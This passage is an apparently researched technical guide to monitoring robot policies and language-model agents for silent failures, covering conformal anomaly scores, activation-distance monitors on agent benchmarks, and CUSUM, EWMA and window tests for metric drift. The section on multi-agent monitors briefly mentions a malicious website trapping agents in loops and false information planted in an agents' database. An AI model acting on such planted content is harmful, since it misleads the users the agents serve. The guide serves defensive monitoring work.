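In another test, the simulated robot began under normal conditions, and Cao and colleagues added camera noise after about a minute. The anomaly score jumped when the noise began, which suggests the method can raise an alarm mid-episode. They did not set an alarm threshold, so the test doesn't show how many false alarms the monitor would raise.

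A more ambitious version predicts how well the robot will do. In *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, Cao, Gautam and colleagues add checkers for the robot's progress and estimate its final performance from the most similar past runs. The method requires data from both normal and abnormal runs. The researchers acknowledge that writing checkers takes effort designers could have spent improving the robot itself.

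### Learning a score from successful episodes

Xu and colleagues developed FAIL-Detect, which monitors robot policies that learn from human demonstrations. It learns its anomaly score from successful data alone and needs no handwritten checkers. They compared several scores, each with a time-varying conformal band, and two did best.

One method uses random network distillation, which trains a network f to reproduce the outputs of a network g, whose weights are random and fixed, on data from successful demonstrations. The score is ‖g(x) − f(x)‖², where x is the robot's current observation and planned actions. Because f has learned to match g only on familiar data, the score tends to grow when x is unfamiliar.

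The other score, logpZO, uses a network that transforms observations from successful episodes into noise vectors z with a standard normal distribution. An unfamiliar observation tends to end up unusually far from zero, so the score is ‖z‖². It takes about 0.04 seconds per step to compute, so it can run while the robot moves.

Xu and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes left unflagged. Guessing gives 50%. Balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots that folded towels and cleaned up spills. A monitor with 76% balanced accuracy could, for example, detect 80% of failures but flag 28% of successes, so monitors this accurate are useful but still raise many false alarms. Both averages use the best score for each test, which an operator couldn't identify in advance without data from failures.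 logpZO had the most consistent results, so it is the best choice for an operator who has to commit to one score, though its accuracy will probably be somewhat lower than these averages.

Changed conditions caused much bigger problems on the real robots than in simulation. Xu and colleagues crumpled the towel and placed a blue spatula next to it, or gave the cleaning robot a green towel instead of a white or grey one. With bands calibrated under the original conditions, most scores did worse, and in some settings they flagged nearly every successful episode. In simulation, where the camera moved up by 10 centimetres mid-task, the original bands worked well.

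Xu and colleagues point out that many of the successes under changed conditions were slow or jerky, and suggest that these should perhaps count as failures. But for an operator who needs only a folded towel, the alarms on these episodes were false. Calibrating a separate band on successes from the new conditions reduced the false alarms. To do this, the operator must notice the change and then collect successful episodes, which is difficult when the robot now usually fails.

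### Consistency between successive plans

A monitor can avoid some of these false alarms by watching how the robot behaves as well as what it sees. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor called Sentinel, whose main score measures whether the robot keeps to its plans. A policy might plan its next 16 movements, carry out the first eight and then make a new plan. The last eight movements of the old plan cover the same period as the first eight of the new one, so Sentinel can compare them. If the robot planned to pass an obstacle on the left and now plans to pass it on the right, something may be wrong.

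The policies are partly random, so two single plans can differ even when nothing is wrong. Sentinel therefore draws many plans each time and computes a statistical distance D between the old and new distributions over the shared period. It adds these distances up as the episode proceeds:

η = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dⱼ

where j is the number of times the robot has replanned. The threshold is a high percentile of the totals from successful episodes. Since the sum can never fall, its final value is also its highest, and a single threshold controls the false-positive rate for the whole episode without a time-varying band.

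Agia and colleagues tested this on simulated robots closing a box. When they changed the box's size and proportions, the policy still succeeded in 41% of episodes. Detectors based on the distance between the new camera images and familiar ones flagged every one of these successes. The consistency score flagged 7% of them and detected 99% of the failures.

But adding up distances can delay the alarm, because the sum starts at zero and takes time to reach the threshold. When Xu and colleagues tried the consistency score on their own simulated tasks, it typically raised alarms only after the average successful episode would have ended. Drawing 256 plans at each step took 1.45 seconds, which was too slow for their real robots. A failed episode that runs until the time limit also accumulates a larger sum than a short successful one, so the score may partly measure how long an episode has run.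 It doesn't measure only duration, though, since Agia and colleagues found that the sum also grows faster when the policy is failing.

The consistency score also misses failures in which the robot acts consistently but wrongly, such as steadily putting an object in the wrong place. In tests where most failures were of this kind, it detected only 44% of them. Agia and colleagues added a vision-language model to assess from video of the episode whether the robot is making progress. Together, the two methods detected 93%, while the false-positive rate rose by 7%. The tests covered two simulated tasks, one using OpenAI's GPT-4o as the vision-language model and the other using Anthropic's Claude. GPT-4o took an average of 14 seconds to respond, which is acceptable for a robot that is stuck but too slow for one about to knock something over. Newer models may be faster and more accurate.

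On a real robot that pushes a chair into place, the combined monitor detected all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful episodes. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because Agia and colleagues had only ten successful episodes for calibration, too few for any conformal threshold to guarantee a false-positive rate below about 9%.

Sentinel raises an alarm if either of its two parts does. Römer and colleagues instead require two signs together over a sustained period: the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its planned actions are uncertain. They measure uncertainty with an entropy score because plain variance would be high whenever the robot has two good options, such as passing an obstacle on either side. If each part flags 5% of successful episodes, requiring both keeps the false-alarm rate at 5% or less, while accepting either can raise it to 10%. Römer and colleagues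 report higher accuracy and earlier alarms than existing methods in five environments. But a robot can plan the wrong actions with low uncertainty, and a monitor that requires both signs is likely to miss such failures. An operator who worries most about them is better off accepting alarms from either part and tolerating more false ones.

### Agents that fail without an error

Naagarajan and Streif applied a distance score to language-model agents. In their test set, SILENT-Bench, agents serve simulated customers of an airline or a shop by looking up and changing records in a database. An episode succeeds if the database ends in the correct state, whatever the agent tells the customer. Most failures were omissions, in which the agent stopped early, often with a polite offer to transfer the customer to a person.

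The monitor reads the agent's internal activations in the last layer of the model, just before each action. It computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each activation over the steps of trusted successful episodes, and then scores a new step t as

zₜ = ‖(hₜ − μ)/σ‖ / √d

where hₜ is the list of activations and d is its length, 4,096 for the main agent. A step that is one standard deviation from the mean on every activation scores 1. The episode's score is the highest zₜ of any step. The model has already computed the activations, so scoring an episode takes only about a millisecond.

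The main test had 660 episodes, including the 64 trusted successes. Naagarajan and Streif scored each success against a reference built from the others, and compared the activation distance with simpler signals:

| Signal | AUROC, all episodes | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation distance | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Transcript length | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
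| Text similarity to successes | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| Verdict of a language-model judge | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |

Counting steps worked almost as well as reading activations for the airline, where failing agents tended to work longer before giving up. It worked much less well for the shop, where failing episodes were slightly shorter than successful ones. The main advantage of the activation distance is that it worked about equally well in both. But part of its performance comes from episode length, since its AUROC fell to 0.679 when Naagarajan and Streif statistically removed the effect of length.

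The text score's performance depended heavily on which model played the customer. In a smaller set of episodes, its AUROC was 0.805 with GPT-4o as the customer and 0.547 with an open model. The activation distance had AUROCs of 0.781 with GPT-4o and 0.810 with the open model. A text monitor that works well in simulation may therefore do much worse with real customers.

The judge was another language model, which read the transcript and estimated the probability that the agent had failed. It called 99% of the episodes failures, and its probabilities ranked them no better than chance. A successful episode can end with the same polite transfer as a failed one, so the transcript alone may not show whether the agent succeeded. A judge that could inspect the database would find this much easier to determine. Naagarajan and Streif tested only one judge with one prompt, but they cite a broader test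 in which none of five judges exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 with any of five prompting strategies.

Failures with no visible sign were the hardest to detect. In episodes without a tool error message, the activation distance had an AUROC of 0.624 (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.72, from 73 failures and 62 successes), which is probably better than chance, but not by much. Its AUROC was also only moderate on arithmetic and financial questions, where the agent fails by confidently giving a wrong answer, ranging from 0.63 to 0.81 across seven combinations of model and task.

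Summarizing an episode by its highest step score was the best method, or tied for best, on only three of 13 sets of episodes. Averaging the three highest scores often worked better on arithmetic, probably because a wrong answer disturbs several steps slightly. On one model, it raised the AUROC from 0.809 to 0.853. The maximum is better suited to agents that give up in a single step, so an operator needs to know how the agent tends to fail before choosing between the two.

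Most alarms would be false at realistic failure rates. Naagarajan and Streif combined the activation distance with tool errors and text similarity, and set the threshold to flag 10% of successful episodes. On the smaller set of episodes, this monitor detected 63% of failures. If 5% of episodes fail, 25% of its alarms would be correct, and if 1% fail, 6% would be. With the threshold set to flag 5% of successes, it detected 58% of failures, and 38% and 10% of alarms would be correct at those failure rates. The threshold was estimated from only 21 successes in the smaller set, so the real false-positive rate could easily be twice the target.

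Omissions can often be corrected afterwards. Only 66 of the 596 failed episodes contained a step after which the goal was out of reach. In the other 89%, someone could still have completed the task after the agent stopped, so an alarm at the end would have been useful. For robots, an alarm at the end is often too late, because physical errors such as dropping a glass can't be undone.

### Small and contaminated reference sets

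An operator may have only a few trusted episodes, and some of those may be unnoticed failures. Naagarajan and Streif tested both problems on the set with 21 successes. The AUROC of the activation distance was 0.842 with all 21, stayed above 0.81 with only five, and was 0.803 with three. These figures are slightly too high because the reference included some of the successes used in the test. Scoring each success against only the others lowered the full-set figure to 0.781.

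They then added failed episodes to the reference until these made up 30% of it. The AUROC of the activation distance hardly changed, at 0.849, but the AUROC of the text score fell from 0.857 to 0.753. The activation reference is an average over steps, and most steps in an omission are normal until the agent stops, so adding omissions changes the average little. The text reference averages one summary per episode, so each failure adds its unusual ending to the average.

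However, AUROC measures only how well the monitor ranks episodes. With five successes, the smallest possible conformal p-value is 1/6, so the operator can't set a threshold that reliably flags only 10% of good episodes. Hidden failures would also raise the threshold, even if they left the ranking unchanged. A small or doubtful reference is therefore good enough to decide which episodes to review first, but a fixed alarm threshold needs more and cleaner data.

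The reference also needs updating when the agent changes. After Naagarajan and Streif made the agent's choice of words more random, a mild change to the same model, the old reference gave an AUROC of 0.793 and a new one gave 0.814. They advise operators to recalibrate for every deployment. Their main agent was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024 that succeeded in fewer than 10% of the main episodes. Stronger agents would supply trusted episodes much faster, but their failures may look different.

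### Agent monitors that need labelled failures

Several other agent monitors train on normal episodes but still need failures at some stage. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) monitors systems in which several language-model agents work together. One autoencoder learns the normal pattern of running times, tool calls and similar data, another learns the normal pattern of the agents' text, and a third combines what the first two have learned. The autoencoders were trained on more than 2,000 normal episodes per application, but the alarm threshold was the one that worked best on a validation set in which half the episodes were anomalous.

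Even with this help, the combined monitor flagged 27% of normal episodes on average and detected 77% of the anomalous ones. Its accuracy was 94% when a malicious website trapped the agents in loops, which changes the whole course of an episode. Accuracy was 66% for biased answers and fell to 48%, about the same as guessing, when someone had planted false information in the agents' database. The text autoencoder alone reached 72% on the planted information, so adding the running data made the result worse. The monitor's main advantage over language-model judges is speed. It takes less than 0.06 seconds per decision, while they take more than eight.

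*Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reports better results for SVDD, a one-class detector trained on normal episodes. It was 96% accurate on one system and 90% on another, compared with 98% and 95% for a classifier trained on labelled failures. However, the researchers used labelled failures to choose the detector's settings. They also labelled an episode as a failure if it called any agent or tool more than once, although repeated calls can be reasonable. A detector can partly reproduce this rule by counting steps, and step and tool counts were among the most important inputs. On the second system, the reported figures imply that SVDD flagged about a quarter of the normal episodes. The failures it missed were mostly short episodes in which the agent took a wrong path without repeating itself.

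Other monitors learn directly from failures. *TrajAD* (2026) trains on both normal and anomalous episodes, on the grounds that a model needs examples of failure to learn where normal behaviour ends. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) trains a network to recognise plans that don't fit the task or don't make sense as a sequence. On test sets with equal numbers of good and bad plans, it reaches F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.94, where F1 combines precision and detection rate. Standard methods without labels scored at most 0.69 in the same study, barely better than the 0.67 that comes from flagging every plan.

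| Monitor | Data for fitting | Where labelled failures are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Naagarajan and Streif | Successful episodes | Nowhere in fitting or setting the threshold |
| Pathak and colleagues, SVDD | Normal episodes | Choosing the detector's settings |
| Solomon and colleagues | Normal episodes | Choosing the threshold |
| *TrajAD* | Normal and anomalous episodes | Training |
| Advani | Labelled episodes, according to Naagarajan and Streif | Training and choosing the model |

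Labelled failures did not always help much. Naagarajan and Streif used them to tune the weights of their three signals, but the AUROC rose only from 0.859 to 0.862. A classifier trained on the activations did worse than the plain distance, though it had only 21 successes to learn from, and the result could be different with thousands of labelled episodes.

Activation distance is a good first choice for an operator who runs an open model and has a few dozen confirmed successes. Operators who use a hosted model usually can't read its activations, but they can record the number of steps and any tool errors, and compare both with successful episodes of the same type of task. In the SILENT-Bench tests, tool errors alone had an AUROC of 0.684, so these records are worth keeping, even though they will miss failures that affect neither measure.

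## Detecting a lasting shift of known form in a metric stream

An alarm that checks each case separately can miss a small lasting drop, as in the earlier series of twenty confidence values. Suppose a classifier's confidence averages 0.92 in normal operation, with a standard deviation of 0.04, and the average then drops to 0.90. Assume for now that the values are independent and normally distributed.

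A Shewhart chart flags any value more than three standard deviations from the mean. The lower limit here is 0.80, and the upper limit doesn't matter because confidence can't exceed 1. About 0.13% of values fall below 0.80 before the drop and 0.62% after it. The first alarm therefore comes about 160 cases after the drop, on average, and it looks the same as the false alarms that occur every 740 cases without a drop. Raising the lower limit to 0.84 shortens the wait to 15 cases but causes a false alarm every 44 cases.

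The drop is half a standard deviation, so a single value provides very little evidence of it. A detector has to add up the evidence from many values.

### Deriving the CUSUM

Let f₀ be the probability density of the metric in normal operation and f₁ its density after the shift. The evidence in one value x is the log-likelihood ratio

Z = ln( f₁(x) / f₀(x) )

which is positive if x is more probable after the shift and negative if it is more probable before. If the operator suspected that the shift came right after case ν, the evidence for this by case n would be the sum of Z from case ν + 1 to case n. The operator doesn't know ν, so the CUSUM uses the starting point that gives the largest sum:

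Wₙ = max over ν of (Zᵥ₊₁ + … + Zₙ)

There is no need to recompute every sum at each step. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, give the equivalent rule

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + Zₙ), starting from W₀ = 0

with an alarm when W reaches a threshold a.

The sum resets at zero because the method chooses the starting point with the most support. If the running sum is negative, the earlier values favour "no shift", so a shift that starts now has more support than one that started earlier. Without the reset, the sum would keep falling during months of normal operation, and after a real shift it would have to make up that entire drop before it could trigger an alarm.

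For a normal metric whose mean drops from μ₀ to μ₁ while its standard deviation σ stays the same, the log-likelihood ratio simplifies to

Z = ((μ₀ − μ₁)/σ²) × ((μ₀ + μ₁)/2 − x)

In the example, this is 12.5 × (0.91 − x). Values below 0.91, the midpoint of the two means, count as evidence of the drop. The constant 12.5 only changes the units, so the operator can leave it out and compute

Cₙ = max(0, Cₙ₋₁ + 0.91 − xₙ)

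The usual textbook form measures everything in standard deviations. It updates S = max(0, S + y − k), where y = (μ₀ − x)/σ, and raises an alarm when S reaches h. The allowance k is half the size of the shift, here 0.25.

Here is the calculation for twelve invented values, with the drop after case 4 and an alarm threshold of 0.12 for C, which corresponds to h = 3:

| Case | Confidence | 0.91 − x | C |
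|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | −0.03 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.95 | −0.04 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.93 | −0.02 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0.91 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 9 | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.94 | −0.03 | 0.08 |
| 11 | 0.89 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

The alarm comes at case 12, eight cases into the drop. No value is below 0.86, so the Shewhart chart would have flagged nothing.

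The CUSUM also gives a rough estimate of when the shift began. C was last zero at case 3, so the best estimate is case 4, which is one case too early. The average from case 4 onward, 0.894, is an estimate of the new mean. Both estimates help the operator decide which past predictions to recheck.

The same method works for a metric that isn't normally distributed, as long as the operator can write down its distributions before and after the shift. Suppose 5% of an agent's episodes usually contain a tool error, and the operator wants to detect a rise to 10%. Each episode with an error adds ln(0.10/0.05) = 0.69 to the sum, and each episode without one subtracts 0.054. If true outcomes become available, a CUSUM can also check a model's predicted probabilities. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) uses one to detect whether and when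 those probabilities stop being calibrated.

### Average run length and detection delay

The average run length is the mean number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the number of observations from the change to the alarm. A higher threshold increases both.

The statistician David Siegmund derived an approximation that gives both numbers for a normal metric:

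(e^(−2mb) + 2mb − 1) / (2m²), with b = h + 1.166

Here m is the average step of the sum in standard deviations. For the average run length, m is −k. For the average delay after a shift of δ standard deviations, m is δ − k. If m is zero, the formula becomes b². With k = 0.25 and a drop of half a standard deviation, it gives:

| Threshold h | Average run length | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 | 10 |
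| 8 | 740 | 29 |
| 13.1 | 10,000 | 49 |
| 17.7 | 100,000 | 67 |

The threshold in the worked example would cause a false alarm about every 40 cases, far too often for most uses. Raising it makes false alarms much rarer but adds little delay, because the average run length grows exponentially with the threshold while the delay grows only in proportion to it. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 18 cases to the delay. For a model that handles 1,000 cases a day, the third row corresponds to a false alarm every ten days and a delay of just over an hour.

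The time to a false alarm varies widely. Even with an average run length of 10,000 cases, there is about a 10% chance of a false alarm in the first 1,000.

*KAISEN* (2026) shows the same trade-off on risk models for 16 diseases, monitored in windows. It tested each threshold on 48 runs, each with an inserted shift. Raising the CUSUM threshold from four standard deviations to eight increased the average run length from 10 windows to 52 and the mean delay from 1.5 windows to 2.9. The CUSUM also detected the shift in fewer runs, 38 instead of 41, and the mean delays include only the runs in which it detected the shift.

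### The shortest possible delay

In 1971, Lorden asked which detector has the shortest delay among those with an average run length of at least γ. He judged each detector by its worst-case delay, with the least favourable moment for the change and the least favourable values before it. The CUSUM's worst case is a change that comes when the sum is at zero. Lorden proved that the CUSUM's worst-case delay approaches the best possible as γ grows. In 1986, George Moustakides proved that the CUSUM is exactly optimal by this criterion for every γ.

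For large γ, the delay is approximately

ln γ / I

where I is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of f₁ from f₀, which is the average of Z after the change. The reasoning is short. If nothing has changed, a sum that starts at a given case has a probability of at most e⁻ᵃ of ever reaching the threshold a. False alarms therefore come no more often than once in eᵃ cases on average, so a = ln γ is high enough. After the change, the sum grows by I per case on average, so it takes about ln γ / I cases to get there.

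For a shift of δ standard deviations in a normal mean, I = δ²/2. The drop from 0.92 to 0.90 has δ = 0.5 and I = 0.125, so with an average run length of 10,000 the delay is

9.21 / 0.125 ≈ 74 observations

Siegmund's more accurate formula gives 49 observations. The results differ because a threshold of ln γ is higher than necessary, and in this example would produce an average run length of about 143,000 instead of 10,000. The simple formula is still useful for planning because it shows how strongly the delay depends on the size of the shift. By this formula, a shift of one standard deviation would take about 18 observations to detect, and a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation would take about 295. The rise in tool errors from 5% to 10% has a divergence of only 0.021, so detecting it would take roughly 450 episodes.

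These results depend on the worst-case criterion and assume independent values with known distributions before and after the change. Bartroff and Tartakovsky cite a comparison of the CUSUM with the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, which adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible starting points instead of picking the largest. The CUSUM had the shorter delay for early changes but the longer delay for late ones.

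The operator rarely knows the size of the shift in advance, but a rough guess is usually good enough. With k = 0.25 and an average run length of 10,000, the CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation after about 18 cases, compared with 15 for a CUSUM designed for that shift. Lorden also analysed a version that tries many shift sizes and uses the one that fits best. For large γ, this version's delay is close to the best possible for each size, but it takes more computation than a CUSUM designed for a single size.

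### Shewhart, EWMA and CUSUM charts compared

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart is another way to combine evidence over time. It updates a smoothed value

zₙ = λxₙ + (1 − λ)zₙ₋₁

and raises an alarm when z is more than Lσ√(λ/(2 − λ)) from the baseline mean. A small λ gives the chart a long memory, and λ = 1 turns it into a Shewhart chart. With the common settings λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938, the lower limit for the confidence stream is 0.881.

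The online textbook chapter *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* lists the average number of observations before an alarm for charts that watch for shifts in both directions:

| Shift in standard deviations | Shewhart, three deviations | EWMA, λ = 0.2 | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 40 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
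| 2 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

After a shift of half a standard deviation, 0.64% of values lie outside the Shewhart limits, so the chart takes an average of 1/0.0064, or about 155, values to raise an alarm. For the CUSUM, the average step is zero because the shift equals k, so Siegmund's formula gives an average of (5 + 1.166)², or about 38, values. The Shewhart chart therefore takes about four times as long to detect the shift, even though it also raises more false alarms.

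The gap is much wider when both methods have the same false-alarm rate. With an average run length of 10,000, a Shewhart limit for drops only would take about 1,550 cases to detect the half-deviation drop, while a CUSUM with k = 0.25 takes 49 cases.

The setting k = 0.5, which Bourazas (2026) describes in *Statistical Process Control* as a common default, is designed for a shift of a full standard deviation. Lowering k to 0.25 at the same false-alarm rate would reduce the 38 observations to about 30.

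Averaging makes a Shewhart chart far more competitive with a CUSUM. Averages of 20 confidence values have a standard deviation of 0.009, so the drop to 0.90 is more than two standard deviations. A lower limit at three standard deviations detects the drop after about 90 cases, with a false alarm every 15,000 cases. A CUSUM on single values with the same false-alarm rate takes about 52 cases. An operator who already has a dashboard of batch averages may find the Shewhart chart good enough, but the batch size has to suit the size of the shift.

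The Shewhart chart detects very large shifts slightly faster, so the chapter mentions running it alongside a CUSUM. The choice between EWMA and CUSUM matters little at these settings.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024), Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration compared a three-deviation rule with a CUSUM on simulated streams of medical images. They measured how similar each image's features were to those of familiar images and averaged the results over each day's 100 images. After 30 days, they raised the share of CT images taken from the wrong angle from at most 1% to between 3% and 5%. The CUSUM raised an alarm within two days. The three-deviation rule flagged only day 37, which an operator could easily have dismissed.

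In the CT test, the network that computed the features had trained on labelled images from both kinds of angle, so the monitoring did not rely on nominal data alone. In a second test, on chest X-rays, the network had trained on no images of the wrong kind, and the CUSUM still detected the shift in one day. When Zamzmi and colleagues mixed children's X-rays into a stream of adult ones, the CUSUM also reacted quickly, but it had raised several false alarms before the change.

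Two additions to the basic CUSUM are useful in practice. After repairing a model, the operator can start the sum at h/2 instead of zero, in case the repair didn't work. According to the textbook chapter, this reduces the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 observations to 6.4, while the average run length between false alarms falls only from 465 to 430. The operator can also run a second CUSUM on the spread of the metric, since a model may become very confident on some cases and unsure on others while its average confidence stays the same. A CUSUM designed for this detects a 32% increase in the standard deviation after about 34 observations, compared with 158 for a Shewhart chart of the same quantity, when both give a false alarm about every 251 observations.

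### When the baseline comes from too few cases

The formulas assume the operator knows the baseline mean exactly. In practice, the operator estimates it from nominal data, and any error in the estimate enters the CUSUM with each new value. If the estimated mean is 0.924 when the true mean is 0.92, ordinary values look slightly low, and the sum rises too easily.

For the CUSUM with k = 0.25 and an intended average run length of 10,000, an estimate that is one standard error too high has these effects:

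| Baseline cases | Standard error of the mean | Actual average run length |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0040 | 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.0013 | 5,300 |
| 10,000 | 0.0004 | 8,100 |

An estimate that is too low makes the CUSUM slower to detect a shift. If the estimate comes from 100 baseline cases and is one standard error too low, the average run length is about 89,000 and the detection delay rises from 49 cases to 73.

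The average over possible baselines can therefore be misleading. The mean of 1,500 and 89,000 is about 45,000, which is better than the target, but an operator with the baseline that gives 1,500 gets nearly seven times as many false alarms as intended. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* likewise notes that estimated limits can make early false alarms more likely even when the average run length increases.

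*Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (Gandy and Kvaløy, 2011) measured this for a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and a target average run length of 100. With 50 baseline cases, the true average run length was below 50 more than a fifth of the time. The effect was still substantial with 1,000 cases.

Gandy and Kvaløy propose raising the threshold by an amount that reflects the uncertainty in the baseline. The operator resamples the nominal cases with replacement, perhaps 1,000 times. For each resample, the operator re-estimates the mean and standard deviation and computes how much higher the threshold would have to be to compensate for the error in these estimates. Raising the real threshold by an amount that covers 90% of the resamples gives about a 90% chance of reaching the target. In Gandy and Kvaløy's simulations, this increased the delay only slightly. The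 correction is larger when the operator wants to detect very small shifts, and at some point it is better to collect more nominal data.

Resampling the recorded values also helps with metrics that are not normally distributed. Confidence usually isn't, because it can't exceed 1 and often has a long tail of low values. A long tail in the direction of the alarm produces extra false alarms. For example, with k = 0.5 and a target of 200, the threshold should be about 3.5 for a normal metric but about 4.9 for a strongly skewed one (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom). When Gandy and Kvaløy tested skewed data, thresholds based on a normal distribution missed the target, while those based on resampled values did well, particularly with 500 baseline cases.

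### When successive values are correlated

The CUSUM is designed for independent values. Correlation between neighbouring values reduces the effective sample size, so a few low values in a row are weaker evidence of a shift than they would be if the values were independent. *EWMA and CUSUM Control Charts in the Presence of Correlation* (1997) shows numerically that correlation can significantly change the properties of both charts.

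In the confidence example, a rough calculation suggests that even a mild correlation of 0.2 between neighbouring values would reduce the average run length from 10,000 to between 1,000 and 2,000, and that a correlation of 0.5 would reduce it to a few hundred.

If the correlation ρ is stable, the operator can predict each value from the previous one and run the CUSUM on the prediction errors:

eₙ = (xₙ − μ₀) − ρ(xₙ₋₁ − μ₀)

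These errors are independent if each value depends on the past only through the previous value. In *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure*, Polunchenko and Raghavan (2017) found that CUSUMs for this kind of stream perform slightly better than the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, regardless of how strong the correlation is.

This corrects the false-alarm rate but can't recover the lost information. A lasting drop moves the prediction errors less than it moves the values, because the prediction already includes part of the drop. With ρ = 0.5, the divergence I falls to a third, matching the reduction in effective sample size. The approximate delay in detecting the half-deviation drop rises from 74 observations to about 221.

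A simpler solution for conversations and robot episodes is to average the metric over each one and treat that average as a single observation. The delay is then measured in conversations or episodes, and the threshold depends on how much the averages vary in normal operation. The operator should check that the averages are not correlated with each other, as they could be if one user starts many similar conversations in a row.

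### When the shift is gradual

A CUSUM is designed for a sudden jump, but it also detects gradual change. *CUSUM Control Charts*, the manual for the statistics program JMP, recommends it for both. It takes longer to detect a gradual change, because the decline is at first too small to make the sum grow.

Suppose average confidence falls by 0.0001 per case. It reaches 0.91 after 100 cases, and until then the sum still tends to return to zero. With k = 0.25 and h = 13.1, the alarm typically comes a little under 200 cases after the decline began, when the average is close to 0.90. A sudden drop to 0.90 would have triggered it after about 49 cases. A slower decline takes longer to detect, but average confidence has fallen less by the time of the alarm.

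An operator who expects slow declines can run a second CUSUM with a smaller k, such as 0.1, and raise both thresholds to keep the total number of false alarms the same. The baseline then has to stay fixed. Its mean also has to be even more accurate, because an error of 0.1 standard deviations would cancel the whole allowance and cause frequent false alarms.

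## Detecting a shift whose form is not known in advance

A CUSUM designed for a drop in average confidence can miss other kinds of change. Suppose a classifier's confidence is normally distributed with a mean of 0.92 and a standard deviation of 0.04. After a change, half the values are 0.88 and half are 0.96. The mean and standard deviation haven't changed, so a CUSUM on either one can't detect the change, even though the model now treats two groups of cases differently. An operator who only has data from normal operation can't list all such changes in advance, and needs a detector that works without a description of the new distribution.

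### Comparing a recent window with the baseline

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares two samples of a metric by the largest gap between their cumulative distributions:

D = maxₓ |F₀(x) − F₁(x)|

Here F₀(x) is the share of baseline values at or below x, and F₁(x) is the share of recent values at or below x. In the example, 50% of the recent values are at or below 0.88, compared with 16% of the baseline values, so D is about 0.34.

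For a false-positive rate of 5%, the threshold is roughly 1.36 √(1/n + 1/m), where n is the number of baseline values and m is the number of recent ones. With 1,000 baseline values and a window of 100, the threshold is 0.14, so the test would easily detect the change. A drop in average confidence from 0.92 to 0.90 produces a true gap of 0.20. The test would usually detect this drop with a window of 100, but would usually miss it with a window of 25, where the threshold is 0.28.

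The KS test handles one metric at a time. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can compare several metrics at once, or whole feature vectors. It uses a kernel k(x, y), a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical cases and approaches 0 as they move apart:

MMD² = (average k within the baseline) + (average k within the window) − 2 × (average k between the two)

If nothing has changed, recent cases resemble baseline cases as closely as they resemble each other, and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is near zero. To set a threshold, the monitor pools the recent and baseline cases, splits the pool at random into two samples and recomputes the MMD, perhaps 100 times. It raises an alarm if the original MMD is larger than 95% of these values. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the sample size, so MMD is slow on large samples.

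The population stability index (PSI) is common in credit scoring. The operator divides the baseline into ten bins of equal size and computes

PSI = Σᵢ (bᵢ − aᵢ) ln(bᵢ / aᵢ)

where aᵢ is the share of baseline values in bin i and bᵢ is the share of recent values. The usual alarm threshold is 0.2, regardless of sample size, which is a mistake for small samples. When nothing has changed and the baseline is large, the PSI averages about 9/m for a window of m cases. That is 0.18 for 50 cases, just below the threshold, and 0.045 for 200.

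### Repeating the test every day

A window test controls the false-alarm rate of one comparison, but the chance of at least one false alarm grows as the test is repeated, as it does over the steps of an episode. With a 5% chance per test, 81 independent tests have a 98% chance of at least one false alarm. The chance is lower when the tests use overlapping data, but still too high. In *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020) simulated series of 100 normal values with a constant mean. From the 20th value onward, they tested the mean of all the values so far after each new value. At least one of the 81 tests raised a false alarm in 23% of the series. With a level of 0.5% per test, this fell to 3.6%, but it would rise in a longer series.

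Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, ran five detectors once a day for 30 simulated days on an income data set. Besides PSI, KS and MMD, Singh tested least-squares density difference (LSDD), which estimates the difference between two densities, and adversarial validation, which trains a classifier to distinguish recent cases from reference cases. Each day's batch was a random draw from the reference data, so every alarm was false. Singh then shifted one of the 14 features, age, by 5 to 20 years over ten days and counted the days each detector raised an alarm.

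| Detector | False-alarm days out of 30, batches of 50 | False-alarm days out of 30, batches of 200 | Drift days detected, 5-year shift | Drift days detected, 20-year shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 1.6 | 40% | 84% |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 30% | 90% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 8% | 74% |
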